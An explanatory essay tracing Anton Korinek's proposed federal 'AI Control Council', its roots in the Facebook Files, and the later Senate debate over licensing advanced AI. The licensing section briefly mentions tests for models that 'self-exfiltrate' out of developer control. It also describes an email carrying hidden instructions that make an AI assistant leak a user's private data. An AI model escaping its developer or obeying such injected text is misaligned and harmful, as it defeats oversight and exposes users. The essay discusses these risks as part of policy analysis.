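# Anton Korinek's case for a federal agency to regulate advanced AI

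## The Facebook Files and the first calls for an AI regulator, 2014 to 2021

In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek proposed that the United States create a federal agency, an "AI Control Council", to research, monitor, audit and regulate advanced artificial intelligence. He set out the plan in an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, and took most of his evidence from a social media scandal.

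That scandal began in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing a series called the Facebook Files. The series drew on internal research and memos that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied and given to the reporters. The company, which also owned Instagram, renamed itself Meta that October. Korinek treated the series as a case study in AI because software, not editors, selects the posts each of the company's billions of users sees.

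### How a feed ranks posts

Software of this kind is a recommendation system: it predicts what each user will respond to and ranks posts accordingly. When someone opens Facebook, the system first gathers the posts that person could see, from friends, groups and pages. For each one it looks up what the company knows about the post and the reader, such as who wrote it, whether it contains a video, and how often this reader has commented on that friend's posts before. A neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers fit to records of past behaviour, turns these facts into probabilities. It might give a 20% chance that the reader will like the post and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

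score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Whatever the reader does next becomes data for training the network again.

People at the company choose the weights for the probabilities that the network learns. The sum reflects whether a post is true, or whether the reader will be glad to have seen it, only if somebody adds a term for that. Facebook did add some such terms, including penalties for posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Korinek wrote in his Brookings essay that the company's model had about 12 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that it was the largest neural network in the world at the time.

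### Externalities and what an agency can do about them

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook example is factory smoke, which harms neighbours who neither make nor buy the factory's goods. A platform that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, so it has a reason to raise engagement even when doing so harms other people. The concept fits some of the Facebook Files better than others. If a person declines vaccination because of a post and gives a neighbour Covid, the neighbour has suffered an externality in the strict sense. A teenager who feels worse after an hour on Instagram is herself a user, so her case looks more like that of a customer with a defective product.

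Congress can assign either kind of problem to a federal agency. Depending on the statute, the agency may write rules for a whole industry, inspect firms and demand their records, and penalise those that break the rules. Many agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, are part of a cabinet department and answer to the president through it. Independent agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have leaders with fixed terms whom Congress meant to protect from dismissal at the president's will.

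Agencies also differ in when they step in. Under licensing, a firm may not build or release a product until the regulator has approved it, as with new drugs and nuclear reactors. Under auditing, the regulator checks a product's behavior against a standard, and the product may already be in use. Licensing can keep a useful product off the market for years, while an audit may happen only after the product has caused harm.

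### Instagram and teenage girls

The most damaging article in the series was *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). Instagram's researchers had reported in March 2020 that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies thought the app made them feel worse. They had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

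The slide's "one in three" covers only girls who already had body image problems, so quoting the slide alone overstates the finding. The figures are also based on what teenagers believed caused their feelings, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teenagers who stayed off the app. Two Facebook researchers told the *Journal* that some of the studies had small samples and that the direction of causation was unclear. The company's research found that the effects of comparing themselves with others were manageable for most teenagers.

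Still, Wells and colleagues also found that the company kept the research to itself, a finding that does not depend on the survey. When two senators asked for the research in August 2021, Facebook sent a six-page letter without the studies and said it kept them confidential to encourage frank internal discussion. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom the company had invited to its headquarters in January 2020 to discuss teenagers' wellbeing, said nobody there had suggested to him that such research existed. Facebook also tested hiding the count of "likes" on posts, saw no change in users' wellbeing, and released the option anyway after executives argued that it would make the company look good.

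Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misread the research. Instagram's head of public policy, Karina Newton, stood by the studies and said they showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's difficulties, according to Fox Business' *Instagram acknowledges app can harm teens' self-esteem in response to report*. The company then released two of the slide decks and said it was "simply not accurate" that they showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls, as quoted in *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. It added that some of the work drew on only 40 teenagers, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. This is a fair correction to the headline, but it doesn't refute the result for body image,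 the one exception.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence on cause in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, which reports two randomised experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. Some participants deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while the comparison group did so for only one week. Six weeks without Instagram improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the typical spread between people. The average gain for Facebook was also small, at 0.060. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, as the leaked slides would suggest, but the analysis by age and sex was exploratory and the study included no one under 18. In court filings made public in November 2025, lawyers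 for US school districts alleged that Meta had run its own experiment in 2020, found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious, and shelved the project. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their apps compulsively from early childhood. It awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors deliberated over nine days before finding that the companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).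 Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

The states won far larger sums. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and ordered $375 million in penalties. In August the judge added $567 million, most of it for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it would appeal. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, ending a federal trial in Oakland about a week after it began. It also accepted daily time limits for children and a ban on notifications during school hours. The lawsuit grew out of an investigation by state attorneys general that followed the *Journal*'s 2021 articles, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026).

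A settlement does not establish that a platform caused harm, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone. As of early November 2026, only one young person's claim had reached a verdict in the Los Angeles cases. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and so did the first school district, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The two teenagers after that settled with Meta in October and with Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

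The part of the New Mexico ruling most relevant to the question of a new agency is the judge's refusal to order the better age verification the state had asked for. He held that a federal privacy law barred him from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to check their ages, and that it would be unfair to impose age checks on Meta but not on its competitors. Unlike a court, which can bind only the company before it, a regulator can make rules for the whole industry, though it too would have had to work within the privacy law.

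### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* that Facebook did this by scoring posts with new weights, giving one point for a like, five for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment.

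As a hypothetical example, suppose a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a long comment, while a furious political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a long comment. If likes and comments counted equally, the photo would score higher, 0.205 to 0.09. With the new weights, the photo scores 0.35 and the political post 1.25, so the political post ranks higher even if nobody at Facebook wanted more anger.

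Facebook's data scientists warned that the change was rewarding outrage and false claims. Political parties in Europe complained to the company that they now had to attack opponents to get noticed; one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. In his Brookings essay, Korinek went further and linked the change to echo chambers and risks to democracy.

Facebook answered that partisan division had been growing in the United States for decades before the company existed. After Haugen testified to the Senate, it said there was no evidence that it was the primary cause of polarisation. It also objected that she had worked there for less than two years and, by her own account, had not worked on many of the matters she described, Gordon and Ortutay (2021) reported. The argument about polarisation has held up better than the complaint about her experience, which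 carries little weight against documents that her colleagues wrote.

Meta let outside academics test the effects of its feeds during the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranking. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The change had no measurable effect on their political attitudes or their dislike of the other party. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a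 third for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that an engagement-ranked feed quickly makes its readers more partisan, but much weaker evidence against the parties' complaint. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, the posts available to everyone change, including those available to the comparison group, and an experiment on individual feeds cannot detect that. The experiment also lasted only three months, a short time for people who had used the platform for years. And Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the "usual" feed contained less misinformation than it normally would.

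A later experiment on another platform had a different result. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-sorted the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Changing how much hostile political content people saw moved their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So a feed's content can have some effect, but it remains unproven that Facebook's 2018 weights made the country angrier.

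### Vaccine misinformation

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, began a campaign to promote Covid vaccines. Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Emily Glazer (2021), in *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg's Bid to Get America Vaccinated*, reported that opponents of vaccination flooded the comments under the posts the campaign was promoting. An internal memo estimated that 41% of comments on English-language posts about vaccines risked discouraging vaccination. Facebook replied that, in its surveys, vaccine hesitancy among its American users had fallen by about half since January. Korinek later used the episode as an example of an operator who could not get his own system to do what he wanted.

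Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, later tried to measure the harm. They tested how 130 vaccine headlines affected the vaccination intentions of more than 18,000 people, then combined the results with data on how many Facebook users had seen such stories. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did little damage, because few people saw them. Unflagged stories, many of them factually accurate reports from mainstream outlets about rare deaths after vaccination, did about 46 times as much. Using a model, they estimated the loss at roughly 2.3 percentage points of vaccination intention per US user, but they did not observe a drop in vaccinations. If they are right, the *Journal* and Korinek were justified in worrying about the feed, but most of the problem was not misinformation, and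 a regulator who policed only false statements would have missed it.

### Earlier proposals for an agency

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a new federal body before Korinek did, in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He argued that agencies were each dealing with robots separately and without enough expertise. He gave the example of the highway safety regulator, which turned to NASA for engineers when it had to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Calo's commission would have brought together specialists to advise agencies, courts and lawmakers, but it would not have regulated anyone, at least at first.

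In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency with more leverage. It would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, but firms would have a financial reason to seek it, because makers of a certified system would owe damages only if they had been negligent, while makers and sellers of an uncertified one would be liable for the harm it caused even if they had been careful.

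In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. The agency would sort algorithms by how opaque and dangerous they were and set standards for them. It could require a license for the riskiest, keeping them off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective.

In 2018, the advocacy group Public Knowledge proposed an authority closer to Calo's idea. It would advise existing regulators on shared problems such as bias and liability, look for gaps in the law, bring AI experts into government and help coordinate policy abroad. The group did not seek sweeping rulemaking power for the authority, according to Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*.

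Unlike these four, Haugen's call for a regulator had a scandal behind it. She testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2021) hearing on October 5, 2021, two months before Korinek's essay. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) quotes her telling the senators that "there needs to be a dedicated oversight body". The regulator she proposed would have overseen social media companies, not AI in general, and her main reason was a shortage of knowledge. Culliford (2021) reported her saying that the only people trained to understand what went on inside Facebook had learned it there or at a similar company, so the agency should be able to hire them.

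## Korinek's argument and the design of the AI Control Council, 2021 to 2022

Korinek used the documents that Haugen had leaked to argue for a regulator of advanced AI in general, not only of social media. In his Brookings essay he presented Facebook's feed as an early case of the "AI control problem", the worry that people will lose meaningful control over systems that outmatch them. His argument has six steps:

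1. A system that optimises one objective sacrifices other things people care about. Korinek's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter.
2. As systems become more capable and people hand them more decisions, these side effects grow.
3. Capable systems are hard to understand, so a company may fail to make its own system do what it wants.
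4. A system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm other people, and market pressure gives operators a reason to let it.
5. Existing regulation leaves some of these harms uncovered and deals with too many of the others after they have happened.
6. The United States therefore needs a new agency that can act earlier and across industries.

Facebook's ranking never had quite the single objective of the Midas story, but the story's point still applies, in a weaker form, to everything the ranking score left out. Korinek's case for a new agency is easier to dispute, because someone could accept everything he wrote about AI and still prefer to enlarge the existing agencies, tax the harm or make it easier for victims to sue.

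### Direct and social control

Korinek divided the control problem in two because he thought the parts needed different remedies. Direct control means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants, which he saw as a technical problem. Social control means getting the system's goals and effects to fit the goals of society, including people other than the operator, and he saw this as a problem of governance.

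Most of his examples of lost direct control are embarrassing failures that the companies did not intend. Amazon's software for screening résumés was biased against women, Google's photo software labelled Black men as gorillas, and a Microsoft chatbot quickly began posting offensive tweets. Korinek blamed the opacity of neural networks. With enough effort, engineers can explain a single decision a network has made, but they cannot foresee all the decisions it will make.

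Korinek also counted Zuckerberg's vaccine campaign as an example, but it fits less well. The campaign ran into trouble in the comments, which Facebook's ranking rewarded, so two of the company's goals conflicted. A more transparent network would not have settled which goal should take priority.

Korinek regarded most of the problems in the Facebook Files as failures of social control, in which the system raised engagement, as the company wanted, but harmed other people. Suppose, for example, that a new ranking would bring a platform an extra $8 million a year in profit, but the false health advice it spreads would cost people who never use the platform $15 million a year in illness and lost work. The company would adopt the ranking because it gains, and society as a whole would lose $7 million a year, even though the software worked as intended.

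Now suppose a rival already uses such a ranking and would take $10 million a year in profit from a company without it. The company would be $18 million worse off without the ranking than with it, so even managers who cared as much about the $15 million of harm as about their own profits would use it. The $10 million only moves from one firm to the other, so society still loses $7 million. A rule that binds both firms removes this pressure. Korinek made this point when he wrote that regulation could forestall a race to the bottom, and it is his best reason for preferring regulation to voluntary restraint.

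### What the Council would do

The AI Control Council would fund research to improve direct control. Findings about how to control AI help everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them. Yet private companies have the most powerful computers, the most advanced systems and a growing share of the researchers. Korinek hoped that American research would also steer AI in a better direction worldwide.

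For social control, the Council would have four powers:

- It could monitor AI development and decide which systems to oversee, judging by the size of their neural networks, the computing power they used, their reach or other criteria.
- It could order impact assessments, which are studies of a system's effects on the people it touches. It could also choose the measures that companies had to report and run its own audits and experiments.
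- When an assessment found risks or abuses, it could restrict them and enforce the remedy.
- It would publish the lessons, so that other developers could avoid the same problems and consumers, workers and investors could decide which companies to support.

The right to run experiments would have mattered in Facebook's case, because outside academics needed the company's cooperation to test its feeds, while the Council could have tested them without it.

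Korinek wanted the content of an assessment to depend on the system. A social network might report on content moderation, fairness, its users' mental health and its effect on democratic debate. The makers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might have to study whether someone could use it to create new pathogens. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the concerns were misinformation and consumer manipulation. The promise to publish is a problem in the AlphaFold case, because a detailed account of how to misuse such a tool would help the people most likely to try it. Korinek proposed no exception for dangerous findings.

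### Which systems count as advanced

Korinek took the news feed's 12 trillion parameters as a sign of how hard such systems had become to control. *High-performance, Distributed Training of Large-scale Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) reports the same number for a Facebook model called F1. The engineers listed F1 among four production models, but they used it to find out how large a model their new hardware could train, and they did not identify it as the model behind the news feed.

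Most of F1's parameters were entries in a few lookup tables. A recommendation system uses such a table to store a row of numbers for each item, such as a user or a video, and fetches only the rows it needs. Each of F1's largest tables had about 10 billion rows of 256 numbers, or 2.56 trillion parameters, so five of them would exceed 12 trillion. The model needed only about 5 million arithmetic operations to process one example. Another of the four, A3, had 845 billion parameters and needed 784 million operations. F1 was therefore 14 times as large as A3 but did less than a hundredth of the computation per example.

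F1 was probably not the largest network in the world either. A few weeks before Korinek's essay appeared, Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Persia*, described tests of a recommendation model with 100 trillion parameters. They noted that lookup tables can make up more than 99.99% of such a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had already warned in *Import AI 245* (2021) that comparing Facebook's models directly with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was unfair. Tables still hold most of the parameters in Meta's advertising model, which has trillions in its tables and only billions in the rest of the network, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

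The mistake does little to weaken the case for oversight, but it matters for the Council's power to choose its targets. A threshold of a trillion parameters would have caught F1 and missed A3, while a threshold based on computation per example could have caught A3 and missed F1. Neither threshold measures how many people a system affects. Korinek also included reach, which is a better criterion for a feed with billions of users.

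### Sharing work with existing agencies

Many AI systems operate in fields that already have a regulator. Korinek proposed dividing regulatory work according to the effect a system causes, and he illustrated this rule with three cases.

If a self-driving car crashed, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would stay in charge and the Council would lend it expertise. In fields like this, the Council would resemble the advisory commission that Calo proposed in 2014.

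If a social network's recommendations affect teenagers' mental health, the Council would take the lead, because Korinek considered this a new domain that existing regulations did not cover. The Council could require assessments and disclosure, and might later regulate.

His last case is a social network that shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to lower their mood and so push down the stock market. The network then profits from the fall without breaking the rules on market manipulation. Because the effect crosses from social media into finance, the Council would investigate alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.

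Korinek did not say who would decide whether a domain was new, or whose view would prevail if the Council and the Securities and Exchange Commission disagreed. General-purpose models make the rule harder to apply. If people use one language model for medical advice, share trading and propaganda, the Council could be an adviser, a partner and the lead regulator for the same software.

### What the essay leaves open

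In his introduction Korinek promised to analyse how far existing regulation could deal with Facebook, but he did little of this. He asserted that no existing rules covered the feed's effects on mental health and pointed out that companies had noticed their AI failures only after they happened. He did not discuss the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, or Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

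The court cases of 2026 partly tested Korinek's argument. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general used existing law against the harms that he had said existing regulation did not cover, so the gap was narrower than he suggested. But the first verdicts came more than four years after the Facebook Files, which supports his complaint that the system acts late.

Korinek also did not say who would appoint the Council's members, whether the president could dismiss them, how large its budget would be, what penalties it could impose, or how companies could challenge its decisions in court. A short policy essay can reasonably leave the budget to Congress, but the rules on dismissal and court review are harder to defer because they determine whether the Council could act against a large company that had the president's support.

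Tutt had asked for licensing in 2017, but Korinek did not. His Council would intervene once an assessment had found a risk, and companies would not have to finish the assessment before releasing the system. This is hard to reconcile with his criticism of after-the-fact regulation. He could have required assessments before release, but he worried about holding back American companies.

### The aviation and nuclear precedents

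Korinek argued that the United States has regularly created expert agencies when hazardous technologies appeared. He wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) dated from the start of the age of aviation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the start of the nuclear age.

The agencies' own histories contradict him. In 1958, Congress created the FAA after a series of midair collisions and as jet airliners were about to enter service, 55 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, followed in 1967, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The NRC opened in January 1975, nearly 30 years after the first atomic bombs, according to the NRC's *Our History*.

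Korinek would have been more accurate if he had named those agencies' predecessors. Federal regulation of civil aviation began in 1926, when industry leaders urged Congress to act because they thought the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal help on safety. This supports Korinek's claim that oversight can help an industry grow. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and opened the way to commercial nuclear power in 1954.

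The AEC is an uncomfortable model for the Council, though, because the 1954 law told it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The commission tried to protect the public without inhibiting the industry's growth, but during the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. According to the NRC, by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the AEC, giving regulation to the NRC and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

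The FAA kept a similar double mandate for much longer. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, critics asked whether the agency had let cost-cutting affect safety, and Congress removed the FAA's duty of "promoting" aviation that October, according to Lunken in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* Congress had also moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because accident investigators might have to fault the department's own work, according to the NTSB.

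Korinek wanted his Council to fund research, regulate AI and ensure that it did not "handicap advances in AI". The AEC had attempted something similar to the last condition. The Council's conflict of interest would have been weaker than the AEC's, because it would have had no duty to build up an industry and its research would have concerned control. But better control also makes AI products more useful, and Korinek expected companies to build on the Council's findings. If the Council had funded a control method, it might have been slow to criticise the systems that used it.

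Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the research money to another body and by telling the regulator to weigh the burden of its rules without making AI's progress part of its mission. But the two bodies would then compete for AI experts, who Korinek thought were so scarce that the Council would have to be especially attractive to them.

### Delegation and welfare in the 2022 paper

In May 2022 Korinek published a fuller account of the theory, *Aligned with Whom*, with Avital Balwit, then at the University of Oxford (Korinek and Balwit, 2022). They renamed the two problems direct and social alignment and analysed AI as delegation, in which a "principal" gives a task to an "agent". Economists usually study how a principal can use rewards and penalties to influence an agent who has different goals. The designer of an AI system has the more basic task of giving the agent its goals.

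Delegation can fail at three points:

- **Working out the goal.** Mark, one of the paper's invented characters, builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation.
- **Conveying the goal.** Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss, because his brother is in the contact list as Jonathan.
- **Turning the goal into actions.** Ted leaves race out of the data for his résumé software, but the software picks it up from names, addresses and schools and makes biased decisions anyway.

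In a second version of the story, Mark learns about the polarisation and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same, and only Mark's attitude differs. A regulator cannot easily observe an attitude, but it can measure the polarisation and show Mark the result. If he then carries on, he can no longer blame a lack of control. This is a better reason for compulsory impact assessments than any in the 2021 essay.

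To define social alignment, Korinek and Balwit turned to welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether a society is better or worse off. They began with an ideal case in which society operates the AI system itself and can rank every possible outcome. A social welfare function expresses such a ranking by giving each outcome a score. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's wellbeing:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

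Here each u is one person's wellbeing. A version named after the philosopher John Rawls counts only the worst-off person:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

In the invented health-advice example, if a dollar counts the same for everyone, the utilitarian score changes by 8 − 15 = −7, so society should reject the ranking. If the harm were only $5 million, the score would rise by 3 and society should accept it. Under the Rawlsian version, society could still reject it if the loss fell on the worst-off. Korinek and Balwit wanted decisions to take account of externalities, not to eliminate every one.

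Real societies cannot rank every option. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in the 18th century that a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings can always avoid such cycles and meet a few other modest conditions, unless it lets one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore settled for a partial ranking. They define an AI system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the preferences on which society generally agrees. If people agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about B and C, the system must not choose B or C when A is available.

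This definition exposes a weakness in the plan for the Council. Almost everyone agrees that a feed should not make teenagers suicidal, but people disagree about how much anger belongs in politics. Korinek had wanted the Council to examine how social networks affect democratic debate. The Council could measure those effects, but it would have to take a side to order a remedy. Korinek and Balwit saw settling such conflicts as a central task of governance. In the United States, Congress would therefore have to specify which effects the agency may regulate.

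Even where society agrees, operators have a strong incentive to solve direct alignment but a weak one to solve social alignment, or even to look for harm to others. Informal norms can restrain individual engineers, but they affect corporations only through the people who work there. Korinek and Balwit therefore called for formal rules as well, including bans, minimum standards, rights to sue, taxes and impact assessments like those for highways and airports. In the invented example, a $15 million tax would turn the company's $8 million gain into a $7 million loss, so the company would drop the ranking without a ban. Korinek and Balwit also favoured rules that apply directly to AI systems, because it is easier to test a lending algorithm for bias than to test the separate judgements of many loan officers.

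The Council appears only in a footnote, as a way to further these aims. Congress could impose the taxes, courts could hear the lawsuits, and existing agencies could set many of the standards, so the paper strengthens Korinek's case for intervention much more than his case for a single new agency.

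## The debate over licensing and a new agency, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, the same month that Korinek and Balwit mentioned the Council only in a footnote, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced a bill to create a federal commission for digital platforms. Like Korinek's essay, the bill responded to problems with social media. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months, according to MacCarthy's *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (2023).

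Language models pose a different problem for regulators than Facebook's feed does. The feed has one owner and one main use, so an agency can audit it while it runs and order the company to change the ranking. The maker of a language model may sell it to thousands of businesses or publish it for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. An audit after release may then come too late, which is the main reason the discussion moved from auditing to licensing.

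### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

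When asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that one test could check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of its developer's control. Finally, he proposed that independent experts audit the results.

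Altman wanted licences for later systems, closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), not for the models that OpenAI was then selling. He said the easiest way to identify such systems would be by the amount of computation used in training, but he preferred a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

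Marcus wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company gave any product to 100 million people. He also asked for an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and for funding for research to make AI more trustworthy. Existing agencies could each deal with some of the risks, but he thought there were so many risks, and so much to keep up with, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level body.

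Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses, as Korinek had proposed, but she saw no need for a new agency to order the assessments. Existing regulators had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency as well, she said "absolutely", so her disagreement with the other two was partly about what to do first.

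Senator Mazie Hirono identified the weakness in Montgomery's approach. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker cannot classify it as harmless or dangerous before releasing it. Durbin, Booker, Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch all supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Three designs in Congress

Senators had three main designs to choose from by the spring of 2024:

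| Design | Whom it would cover | What it could forbid | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act (2022, revised 2023) | Digital platforms, with extra rules for the most important | Conduct that broke the commission's rules, though a platform would need no licence to launch a product | A new five-member commission |
| Framework by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (September 2023) | Developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Work without a licence, which would depend on testing, risk management and incident reporting | A new independent oversight body |
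| Framework by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (April 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Release without a licence, to prevent biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers | The Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a body drawn from several agencies, or a new agency |

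Bennet's commission was the closest match for Korinek's original case, because it could have regulated Facebook's feed. It would have had authority over the AI that platforms use, as MacCarthy (2023) noted in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, and so would the digital regulator that Graham proposed with Elizabeth Warren. The 2023 revision of Bennet's bill also covered companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms, so it might have applied to ChatGPT. It would not have applied to an AI model that a company did not release.

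Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, proposed the framework that came closest to the Council in breadth. It covered both powerful models and dangerous uses, and went further than Korinek by requiring a licence. But it was a one-page outline and did not specify how advanced a model had to be to need a licence.

Romney's group drew that line at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete that many, so a developer would have to run 10,000 such chips for almost four months. Only a few companies could afford this. Because the plan was so narrow, it would have done nothing about teenagers' mental health, biased software or political misinformation. In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, settled on the Commerce Department and introduced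 a bill to create a review office there. Congress passed none of these plans.

### Korinek's turn to licensing

Korinek himself took up licensing in July 2023, as one of 24 authors of the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of the others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and gave three reasons for regulating them before release:

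- **Unexpected capabilities.** Users had found that a model solves problems much better if they simply ask it to think step by step. A developer's tests can miss abilities that users later discover.
- **Unreliable safeguards.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data.
- **Rapid spread.** Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

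Under their plan, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, have outside experts check the work, and restrict the release according to the risk. An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them might be released with strong safeguards. One that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released. A regulator could enforce this with fines or, for the riskiest models, by requiring a licence for release. It might also require a licence for training, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally.

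Anderljung and colleagues thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessively burdensome, and took no position on whether a new or existing agency should issue them.

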